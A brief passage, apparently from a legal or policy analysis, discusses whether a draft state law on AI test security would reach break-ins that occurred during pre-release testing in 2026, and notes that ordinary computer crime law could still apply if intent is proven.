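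The 2026 break-ins are the most awkward case for the June draft. They happened during testing, before release, so a state law on test security would regulate development even if the hacked company was in that state. The state could still prosecute under its ordinary computer crime law if it could prove that someone intended the break-in.
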